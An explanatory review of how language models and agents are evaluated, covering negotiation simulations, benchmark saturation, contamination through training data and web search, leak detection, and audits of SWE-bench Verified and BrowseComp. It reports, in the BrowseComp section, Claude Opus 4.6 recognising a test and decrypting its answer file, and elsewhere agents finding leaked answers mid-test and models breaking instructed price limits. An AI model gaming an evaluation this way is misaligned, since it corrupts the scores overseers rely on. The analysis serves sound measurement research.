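# Testing language-model agents in simulated social worlds, and the contamination of fixed benchmarks

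## Fixed tests, agents and simulated social worlds

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Developers, customers and governments compare these models using benchmarks, which are standard tests given to many models under the same rules. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability nobody can measure directly. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one.

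GSM8K is a fixed benchmark. Fixed benchmarks, which many papers call "static", are sets of unchanging items, public or private, with a scoring rule. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test as having three parts: the prompts, the expected outputs, and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43.3 percent of benchmarks contained items that the researchers wrote by hand, 42.6 percent reused material from older benchmarks, and 31.2 percent contained some material generated by a language model. Scoring varied less, with 81.3 percent relying at least partly on exact matching. Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40.0 percent, and fewer than a tenth set a complete real-world task.

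### Negotiation as a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice question to test whether a model can negotiate might describe a seller who will take no less than $60 for a used bicycle and a buyer who has just offered $50, then ask for the seller's best reply. The options are to accept, walk away, tell the buyer about the $60 limit, or counter at $85. The answer key lists the counter-offer as correct. A program checks the model's choice against the key, and the model's score is the percentage it gets right over a few hundred such questions.

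This has advantages, since every model faces the same question, marking takes almost no work, and anyone with the items can repeat the test. But a correct answer shows only that the model recognised a standard piece of bargaining advice in a list, not that it would have thought of countering unprompted. Because there is no buyer to respond to the $85, the item also cannot show whether the model would still be holding to $60 after eight rounds of pressure, or whether $85 was the best reply.

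Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a government network for AI measurement, distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a test measures the intended concept, from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world. Both kinds of validity are in doubt for the bicycle question.

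Fixed test items can also leak. Contamination is the exposure of a model, in training or during the test, to material that reveals a test's items, answers or expected outcomes. Test-makers often publish their items so that others can check them, and developers train models on text from the same internet. Some models did worse when researchers rebuilt GSM8K with fresh questions, which suggests that leakage had inflated their earlier scores. Chen and colleagues separate exact contamination, where the training text contains the item word for word, from syntactic contamination, where it contains a reworded version, such as the bicycle question with "bike" for "bicycle". Researchers disagree about whether rewording should count, because it is hard to tell whether a model is remembering or reasoning. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a newer problem, search-time contamination, in which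 a model with web access looks up the answer during the test. This can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was clean when its makers finished it.

A benchmark can also become saturated, even if none of it has leaked. This happens when leading models score so near the top that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Several models now score above 90 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models whose developers no longer report an MMLU score.

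Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure benchmark saturation with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²). The index lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the top five scores are hard to tell apart. On a test of 10,000 questions with a best score of 92 percent and a fifth-best of 90 percent, the index is about 0.78, which they class as high. If the fifth-best score is 82 percent instead, the index is about 0.01. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

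That count depends heavily on how the formula treats test size. It uses the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100, to keep very large tests from dominating the comparison. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although their order changed little. The index also registers scores that cluster at any level, even when all the models are stuck at 30 percent, which they call stagnation. Saturation can also be a good sign, because models that cluster near the ceiling of a valid test have learned to do the task.

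### From a model to an agent

A bare language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps through a program that gives it tools and memory. This program, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some papers), supplies the model's instructions, keeps a record of what has happened, carries out the model's actions, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a survey of social simulation with such agents, lists memory, planning and tool use as the main additions to the model. For agents that play people, it also lists a profile, which might give the character's age, occupation and personality.

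In the bicycle case, a scaffold would give the model its role as seller, its $60 limit and every earlier offer. It would also let the model make a new offer, send a message, look up past prices or leave.

Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, under a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent under Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank, though how much depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared the rankings that different scaffolds gave to the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.852 on one benchmark and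 0.151 on another, with wide margins of error around both.

### Negotiation as an episode

A simulated social environment is a software world in which the tested agent pursues goals among other characters, usually also played by language models. An episode is one complete run of a task in such a world, from the starting state to the final score. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built such an environment in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, for the same ability that the bicycle question was meant to test. An episode in their environment runs as follows.

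To set the starting state, the program picks an item from a catalogue of 2,332 products and randomly draws a price limit for the seller and another for the buyer, within ranges that depend on the item's past prices. For a bicycle that has sold for between $80 and $100, the seller's limit falls between $48 and $72 and the buyer's between $32 and $102. Suppose the limits are $60 for the seller and $90 for the buyer. The program gives each model its own limit and the goal of getting the best price it can without crossing that limit. Neither model receives the other's limit, so neither can determine in advance whether a deal is possible.

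The seller posts a listing price, perhaps $110, and the buyer opens at $65. They then take turns for at most ten rounds. On each turn, a model writes out reasoning that the other side never sees, then takes up to three actions. It can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, check past prices, wait or quit. In this example, the seller comes down to $95 and mentions the new tyres. The buyer goes to $72, the seller to $84, the buyer to $78, and the seller accepts.

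The final state is a sale at $78. Any price from $60 to $90 would have left both sides no worse off, so there was $30 to divide. The seller's share is (78 − 60)/30, or 60 percent, and the buyer's is (90 − 78)/30, or 40 percent. Over many episodes, the program also counts how often a pair of models reaches a deal and how often either one breaks its own limit. In about a third of the random draws, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, for example $50 for the buyer and $60 for the seller. Every price then breaks at least one limit, so the right result is no deal.

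Bergemann and colleagues made formal offers a separate action from messages, so a program can compute these figures without a person or second model reading the conversation. In free conversation, a program cannot easily tell whether "$75" is an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market.

Many tests of customer-service agents use a different scoring method. A simulated user, which is a language model, plays the customer or other person the agent deals with. At the end, a state check compares the final contents of the simulated world with the required result. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that the flight is booked, and the result of the state check depends on whether the reservation is in the database, not on what the agent said.

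Some results leave no such trace. In the *SOTOPIA* environment (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), one character is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer privately aims to pay $80, and the seller to get $90. They have up to 20 turns, in which they can speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave. Each then receives scores on seven scales, including whether it reached its goal, whether it kept its secrets and how the relationship changed. The sale price can't show whether the buyer felt insulted, so Zhou and colleagues used human raters and a judge model, a language model that grades a transcript or an outcome, in this case GPT-4. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, so their scores were not a very firm standard for evaluating the judge.

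### What an episode can and cannot observe

The clearest gain is that an episode puts a model under pressure from an opponent with different goals. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 negotiate with one another as both buyer and seller, with 200 no-deal cases for each pairing. The prompt forbade any deal beyond the model's own limit. When GPT-4.1 was selling to OpenAI's o3, it agreed to such a deal in 23 of the 200 cases, or 11.5 percent. Its average over all five buyers was 2.3 percent, or 23 cases in 1,000, so every lapse came against o3. A multiple-choice question about whether to sell below one's limit would almost certainly not have revealed this, nor would episodes with only the other four buyers.

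Researchers can also use an episode to detect lies. The program records both sides' limits, so if a seller with a limit of $60 writes that $80 is the lowest it can go, a researcher can see that the claim is false. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies honesty and credulity in this way, and varies whether both sides, one side or neither knows the other's limit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) holds the limits fixed and varies how urgently the other side needs a deal, so that researchers can distinguish a model that responds to time pressure from one that merely had more room to bargain.

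The drawback is that the score is harder to interpret. The seller's share of the available gain depends partly on the buyer. For example, o3 took 88.4 percent when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7 percent when it sold to another copy of itself. The share also depends on the scaffold. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt advised the models to open aggressively and pace their concessions, so a high share may reflect following good advice as much as bargaining skill. Chance also affects the result, because the same two models may settle on a different price when they play again.

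An episode between two models also does not show how a person would have answered the $95 offer. *TERMS-Bench* bases the other side's behaviour on the bargaining literature and does not present it as an estimate of what people do. A model that bargains well against such a counterpart may or may not do well against a person selling a bicycle, and more episodes of the same kind would not show which.

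Researchers disagree about how language models should be tested. Some would repair fixed tests by hiding the answers, replacing old items and searching for leaks. Others would replace fixed tests with tasks in simulated societies, as AgentSims proposed in 2023. A third group would trust no simulation until someone has checked its characters against real people in the same situation. They also disagree about whether a simulated world escapes contamination, whether its scores are objective and repeatable, and whether models can be compared fairly when each model's result depends on the other models it interacted with.

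## How test material reaches models and what it does to scores

Some test material reaches language models before the test, in the text developers train them on, and some reaches them during the test, when they search the web. People who disagree about how to test models largely agree on this.

### Leakage through training data

A test posted on the web can end up word for word in a model's initial training data. Copies can also enter through the smaller sets of examples that developers use later to improve particular skills. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, and found at least 49.5 percent of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, there verbatim. ZebraLogic was one of the benchmarks that the Olmo team used to report the model's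 performance. The team has since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data is public.

Companies that keep their training data private also worry about contamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and warns that contamination may have inflated it.

A training example can also reveal the answer to a test item without sharing much of its wording. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a list of lists into one plain list. Olmo 3's training data contains a differently written function, with its own documentation, that does the same job. Spiesberger and colleagues call such pairs semantic duplicates, because learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76 percent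 of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. A translation would have the same effect, since a French version of the bicycle question would have the same answer but hardly any of the same words.

Documents about a test can also reveal its answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data among the material that can remain after a developer removes the questions. For programming tests, a software project's release notes may describe the change that a task requires.

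The last training route is fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on worked answers to half the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, along with ordinary training examples. The model averaged 47.2 percent, compared with 38.4 percent when fine-tuned without the test questions.

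Training on items that merely resemble the test can have a similar effect. Spiesberger and colleagues took MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of it. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on both that half and the half left out of training. Fine-tuning on the training texts closest to MuSR in topic barely changed the score. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed rewritten items into ordinary training examples. For each test item, they included four rewrites per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for the coding benchmark MBPP in Olmo 3's data. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half left out of training than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training.

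These gains may not be inflation, since a model that improves on problems it has never seen has learned something. Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain shallow because the MuSR training did not help Olmo 3 on TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles. But Olmo 3 scored about 28 percent on TrueDetective, against about 24 for random guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any gain to show. In another experiment, training on rewritten MBPP problems raised the score on a different programming test, HumanEval, from 55 to 67 percent, which looks like ordinary learning. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped on either half of ZebraLogic. The experiments are good evidence that scores on new items of a familiar type can be inflated, but weaker evidence that the underlying skill has not improved.

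### Answers found during the test

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents that search and read over many turns come across leaked answers, and how much these help. It uses six sets of medical questions and distinguishes three degrees of leakage: the search results include links to pages about the benchmark, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source passage, or the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

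Finding the answer was the only thing that reliably helped. On MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, the study's main agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It had the right provisional answer 19 percent of the time at the turn when it found the answer, and 79 percent of the time one turn later. The first figure understates what the agent could do unaided, because the researchers counted a turn with no provisional answer as wrong.

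Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4 percentage points on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. That matches the difference between the agent's 24.8 percent score on all 149 questions and its 20.8 percent score on those where no benchmark-related links had come up. The estimate is probably too high, because the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most, and the two groups of questions may not have been equally hard.

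The amount of leakage also depends on where an agent searches. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing examination. Another agent, Valyu, opened no such pages, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed papers, Valyu's leakage rate was 78 percent.

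### How much leakage adds to a score

Suppose a share c of a test's items has leaked, and a model's accuracy is p on clean items and q on leaked ones. Its score is then

score = (1 − c)p + cq

Suppose a model has seen a fraction c = 0.2 of a benchmark's items, and it answers a fraction q = 0.9 of those correctly but only p = 0.5 of the rest. The clean items contribute 0.40 to its score and the leaked ones 0.18, so it scores 0.58 instead of 0.50. The inflation is c(q − p) = 0.08, which is enough to rank this model above one that has seen none of the items and scores 0.55.

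Even widespread leakage inflates a score only slightly when q − p is small. Gemini Deep Research had c = 0.6 on the 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97 percent without web search, so finding leaked answers could raise its score very little. With search it scored 99 percent. Even if the leaks caused the whole difference, q − p would be only about 0.03.

The formula treats leaked items as no easier than the rest, which may well be false. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies of them circulate. Spiesberger and colleagues also found semantic duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems.

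If the leaked items are easier than the rest, comparing the two groups can greatly overstate the effect of leakage. Suppose a fifth of the items leak, and that without leakage the model would get 80 percent of those items right and 42.5 percent of the others, for an overall score of 50 percent. If leakage raises its accuracy on the leaked items to 90 percent, its overall score rises by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 2 points. A researcher who compared leaked items with clean ones would calculate 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.425), or 9.5 points. The right comparison is with how the model would have done on the same items without leakage, which is usually impossible to observe.

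Conversely, the formula underestimates inflation if leakage also raises accuracy on the clean items. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, the model scored 87.9 percent on that half and 87.3 percent on the other. With c = 0.5, the formula gives an inflation of 0.3 points. But the model scored 66 percent before fine-tuning, so the actual rise was more than 21 points.

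### Methods of detecting leaks

Someone who has the training data can search it for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3, and of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4. Such searches find verbatim copies but miss most rewritten ones. Spiesberger and colleagues ran these and several other published checks on the duplicates they had found, and no single check removed more than 6.5 percent of them. All the checks together removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of those from MBPP.

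To find those duplicates, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A judge model then decided which of the closest matches for each test item were real duplicates. Compared with human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates. A test item counted as contaminated if even one of a hundred or more candidates was a duplicate, and at a 5.5 percent error rate, a hundred unrelated candidates would almost always produce at least one false match. A stronger model therefore rechecked the accepted pairs. The result for MBPP looks secure, since about 40 percent of its close matches were duplicates, while the CodeForces result depends more on the second check.

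Companies keep their training data private, so most outsiders cannot search it and have to look for signs of leakage in what the model produces. One method is to remove a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. In the bicycle question, the missing option might be "tell the buyer about the $60 limit". There are many possible wrong answers, so a model that produces this one word for word has probably seen the item. The method gives false alarms when the missing option is easy to guess, as with the last of four evenly spaced numbers. It also misses a model that learned the correct answer from a paraphrase and never saw the options.

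A related method is to give the model the first half of a test item and ask it to complete the rest. An exact completion is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but the text may have come from another source, such as a textbook that the test-makers also used. A failure to complete the item proves little, because the model may have retained the solution but not the wording, or its developer may have trained it not to recite long passages.

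Some test-makers put a unique marker string in their files so that developers can filter them out, and a model that produces the string has probably trained on the file. Chen and colleagues point out that this method relies on developers wanting to avoid contamination. Copies of the questions on other sites may lack the marker. Other detection methods examine how much probability a model assigns to its answers on test items. Wang, Li and colleagues found that these methods become less reliable after later reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

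The remaining method is to write new items that match the old ones in type and difficulty and compare the scores. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic did this for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers. Most of the test's questions and answers had turned up in the training data. Staff rewrote 100 items so that the right answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new items than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that memorisation contributed little to the scores.

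With 100 items, a score near 85 percent has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so this comparison could miss a small effect. The old and new versions must also be equally difficult. Anthropic could not write equivalent versions of enough questions in another test, MMMU-Pro, and left that test out of the report. If training on similar items raises scores on new ones, as it did with MuSR, scores on both versions can be inflated, and comparing them will not reveal the inflation.

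### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from 12 public Python projects. Each task describes a real fault, and the model has to change the project's code to fix it. To succeed, the model must pass tests it never sees, some of which check that the fault is gone and others that the rest of the code still works. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI made the Verified version a year later by having three experts review each of 1,699 original tasks and filtering out the flawed ones.

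In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and the original programmers' fix. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details of the task, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated the evidence of contamination in each reply from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. OpenAI staff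 then reviewed by hand the examples the company published.

All three models reproduced original fixes. Given a short piece of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact change, including the class and method names. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change along with the file name, the method and a programmer's comment, word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

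These examples show that leakage happened, but not how extensive it was. OpenAI did not publish a count of strong cases for each model, so the value of c in the formula is unknown. A model could also have learned the fixes from the projects' public code, without its developer training on the benchmark.

A better clue to the effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the information given. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was probably introduced around Django 4.1, which is in the release notes. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 passed all of them in a scored run, and could have passed none without leaked information, leakage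 on these tasks alone added 6.2 percentage points to its score of about 80 percent.

OpenAI also examined the tests for 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`. That name was not in the task description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features. The description of one task from the mathematics library SymPy covered one fault, but its tests covered three. A further 5.1 percent had miscellaneous flaws.

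The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate may not hold for the other 362 tasks.

Leakage raises scores, but bad tests lower a capable model's score even when no items have leaked. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) cites error rates of 5 percent for GSM8K and 6.5 percent for MMLU. If all the GSM8K errors were wrong answers in the key, a model that never made a mistake would score 95 percent. On SWE-bench Verified the two problems interact, because a model that has seen the original fix knows which function name the tests require. Leakage therefore helps most on tasks with unfair tests, and a rising score could reflect better programming or more exposure to the fixes.

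Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorisation had contributed to Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. A Claude model compared each attempted fix with the original and estimated the probability that it had been memorised, using signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of three Claude models and rescored all three on the rest. At the main setting, this removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so memorisation does not seem to explain most of it. The filter would probably miss cases where a model had learned the fix from release notes but written the code in its own way. Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder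 flagged tasks.

The two companies' findings are hard to fully reconcile. A score of 93.9 percent means about 30 failures among 500 tasks, but OpenAI's reviewers found 82 tasks with flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. Claude Mythos Preview must therefore have passed at least 50 of the 82 in a typical run. The overall score doesn't show whether it memorised those fixes, whether it guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or whether the flaws were less of an obstacle than the reviewers thought.

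OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set on which its probes found fewer and milder leaks. Other developers kept reporting Verified scores. A June 2026 table from R&D World (2026) lists 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 88.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, with no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The BrowseComp case

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, so a model needs web access to take it properly. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it in single-agent runs, where one agent did all the work, and in multi-agent runs, where a coordinating agent divided the work among other agents that did the searching.

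In March 2026, Anthropic corrected both scores after an improved check found answers that the model had reached by unintended means. It counted 11 such answers in the multi-agent run (0.87 percent of the questions) and three that its earlier check had missed in the best single-agent run (0.24 percent). In two of the multi-agent cases, the model identified the test and obtained the test's answers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes.

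The multi-agent rate was more than three times the single-agent rate, perhaps because more agents searching have more chances to find a leak. But the counts are small, and the gap was much narrower for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic applied the same correction to that model, it found 11 cases in the multi-agent run and nine in the single-agent run.

For the multi-agent run of Opus 4.6, Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 affected questions. The model got eight of them right, so the score fell by only three questions, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. The formula also gives an inflation of 0.24 points, with c = 11/1,266, q = 1 and p = 8/11 for the affected questions. In the single-agent run, Anthropic marked the three affected answers wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. That treats p as zero, so it may have lowered the score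 slightly too much.

Both corrections cover only answers the model found during the test. Training data may have had a larger effect. Claude Mythos Preview got 24.0 percent of the BrowseComp questions right when Anthropic gave it no web access and no separate reasoning step. Some of those answers came after long, apparently genuine deduction. Among the short responses, 15.1 percent were right, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. With web access, the model scored 86.9 percent. If it had memorised 15.1 percent of the answers, and those questions were otherwise no easier or harder than the rest, it would have scored about 84.6 percent without memorisation. Memorisation would then have added 2.3 points, roughly ten times the correction Anthropic made to Opus 4.6's score for answers found during the test.

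## The case for repairing fixed tests

Leaked answers and unfair marking are faults in a benchmark's items, and test-makers can replace items. People who would repair fixed tests therefore blame contamination on the failure to keep items secret, not on the format. Leakage adds c(q − p) to a score, so keeping the leaked share c near zero keeps the inflation near zero, whatever q and p are.

Fixed items are easy to mark and rerun, and each can isolate one ability. For example, a question about how a $78 sale divides the gain between buyer and seller tests only that calculation, whereas a low score in a bargaining episode could come from bad arithmetic, bad tactics or a stubborn buyer.

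Shared questions also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of 1,000 questions right. If they answered different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.8 points. If they answered the same questions, and only one model was right on 10 percent of them, the standard error would be 1.0 point, because the questions that both models got right or both got wrong cancel out.

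### Private question banks

The makers of a private test keep the questions and answers on their own server, send each model only the questions, mark the replies and publish the scores. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a private bank of more than 220,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues started with 78,009 exam questions from Chinese universities and used a language model to produce variants, for example by turning one multiple-choice question into several fill-in-the-blank ones. Each run draws 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten disciplines. GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 3 points, and a model's score is the percentage of available points it earns. The models ranked in the same order when Zhang and colleagues drew new samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions.

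A company that runs its model on its own servers still receives the questions, although each run exposes less than half a percent of the bank. Some of the exam questions may already have been online, since they existed before the bank did. Zhang and colleagues have since published the whole bank so that others can reproduce their results, which also lets later models train on it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how six models ranked on the private bank and on two public exam benchmarks, C-Eval and AGIEval. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.657 for both C-Eval and the Chinese part of AGIEval, and 0.714 for the English part. They attribute the differences in ranking to contamination.

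Six models are too few to establish much, since unrelated rankings of six models would produce correlations this strong 11 to 16 percent of the time. The published correlations also do not match the ranks listed in the paper, which give 0.60 for C-Eval and 0.89 for AGIEval as a whole. Zhang and colleagues may have used different sets of models for the two calculations.

Their evidence for leakage is a completion test. They blanked out part of each of 1,000 questions from each source and gave the models three attempts to restore the missing text. Five models appear in both this test and the list of ranks:

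| Model | Completions, private bank | Completions, C-Eval | Difference | Change in rank on C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 136 | +56 | 2 places lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 224 | +45 | 2 places higher |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 76 | 117 | +41 | 2 places higher |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 72 | +36 | 1 place lower |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 62 | +14 | none |

Zhang and colleagues point out that C-Eval ranks Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro too high and that both completed many of its items. But DeepSeek-V3 ranked two places lower on C-Eval, even though it completed more C-Eval items than Doubao-1.5-Pro and had the largest excess over the private bank. If leakage were causing the differences in rank, DeepSeek-V3 should have gained places.

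The completion test is also a rough measure of leakage. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 179 items each from the private bank and the English part of AGIEval, so either models can often guess the missing words or some private questions had leaked too. But the two Chinese-language public sets produced more completions overall, so some leakage is likely.

The rankings could differ for reasons other than leakage. C-Eval consists of multiple-choice questions, while the private bank also has written answers and gives credit for explanations. The top three of the six models scored within 1.5 points of one another on the private bank, so small differences in what the tests cover could reorder them. Leakage may explain part of the disagreement, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

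### Newer items and regenerated items

Another remedy is to record when each question first appeared and score a model only on questions that appeared after its training data ends. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent questions and programming problems for this purpose. However, developers do not always give complete training dates, and a newly published question may be a copy of an older one. New questions may also be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so a change in scores between editions may not reflect a change in the models.

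Test-makers can also generate new items from a template. For the bicycle sale, the template might leave the seller's limit L, the buyer's limit B and the price P blank, and ask what share of the gain the seller received. A generator program fills in the numbers, and a solver program computes the answer, (P − L)/(B − L). In *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from pairs of number grids. In one puzzle, an object moves up the grid, and the generator varies the distance from 1 to 30 squares. From 36 such tasks they produced more than 3,000 puzzles without anyone writing an answer key.

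Templates work only where a program can compute the right answer, so they can't be used to ask for the seller's best reply to a $50 offer. They also change the numbers but not the type of problem, so developers who have the generator can produce as many similar training examples as they like. The MuSR experiments described earlier found that training on similar items can raise scores on new ones by 20 points.

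Islam and colleagues generate more varied test questions from textbooks. One language model reads a chapter and builds a solution as a graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and each link applies a concept from the chapter to reach the next one. The model then writes a multiple-choice question that the graph solves. A second model checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and sends faulty questions back for repair. They produced 1,854 problems in machine learning and finance this way for $515, about 28 cents each.

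Checking the problems takes far more work. Two experts spent 118 hours on a sample, about 24 minutes per problem, and at that rate the full set would take about 750 hours. In random samples, they found wrong answers in 3 of 100 machine-learning problems, none of 80 in corporate finance and none of 22 in personal finance. With only 22 problems checked, the true error rate in personal finance could still be 10 percent. When Islam and colleagues ran the missing-option check described earlier, models succeeded much less often than on older public tests. This is good evidence that the wording is new, but a model could still have learned the same problem from the textbook in different wording.

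Encryption and marker strings protect items that test-makers want to publish, though both prevent accidental leakage better than deliberate leakage. When a test file is encrypted, a program that collects web pages for training picks up only scrambled text, while researchers who have the key can still run the test. But anyone who unlocks the file can repost the questions, and an agent that finds both the file and the key can unlock it during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp.

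### Scoring models on new text

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, do without questions. They collect newly published news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code, and measure how well a model predicts each text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1/2, that token costs 1 bit. If it gave it 1/1,024, the token costs 10 bits. The total cost of a text with tokens x₁ to x_T is

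B = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | the tokens before it)

This is also the length to which an ideal compression program could shrink the text using the model's predictions. Tan and colleagues divide it by the text's original size of 8n bits, where n is its length in bytes, to get the compression rate, 100 × B/(8n). Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. At the 7.46 percent rate that Google's Gemma-4-31B achieved on news, a 3,000-byte article would shrink from 24,000 bits to about 1,790.

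Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 texts from July 2026. Models that compressed scientific papers and code better tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.884 between compression rate and score (lower rates are better). This suggests that compression reflects something about knowledge, though much of the correlation may come from model size. A curve based only on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, accounts for 91.5 percent of the variation in compression, and larger models generally do better on MMLU too.

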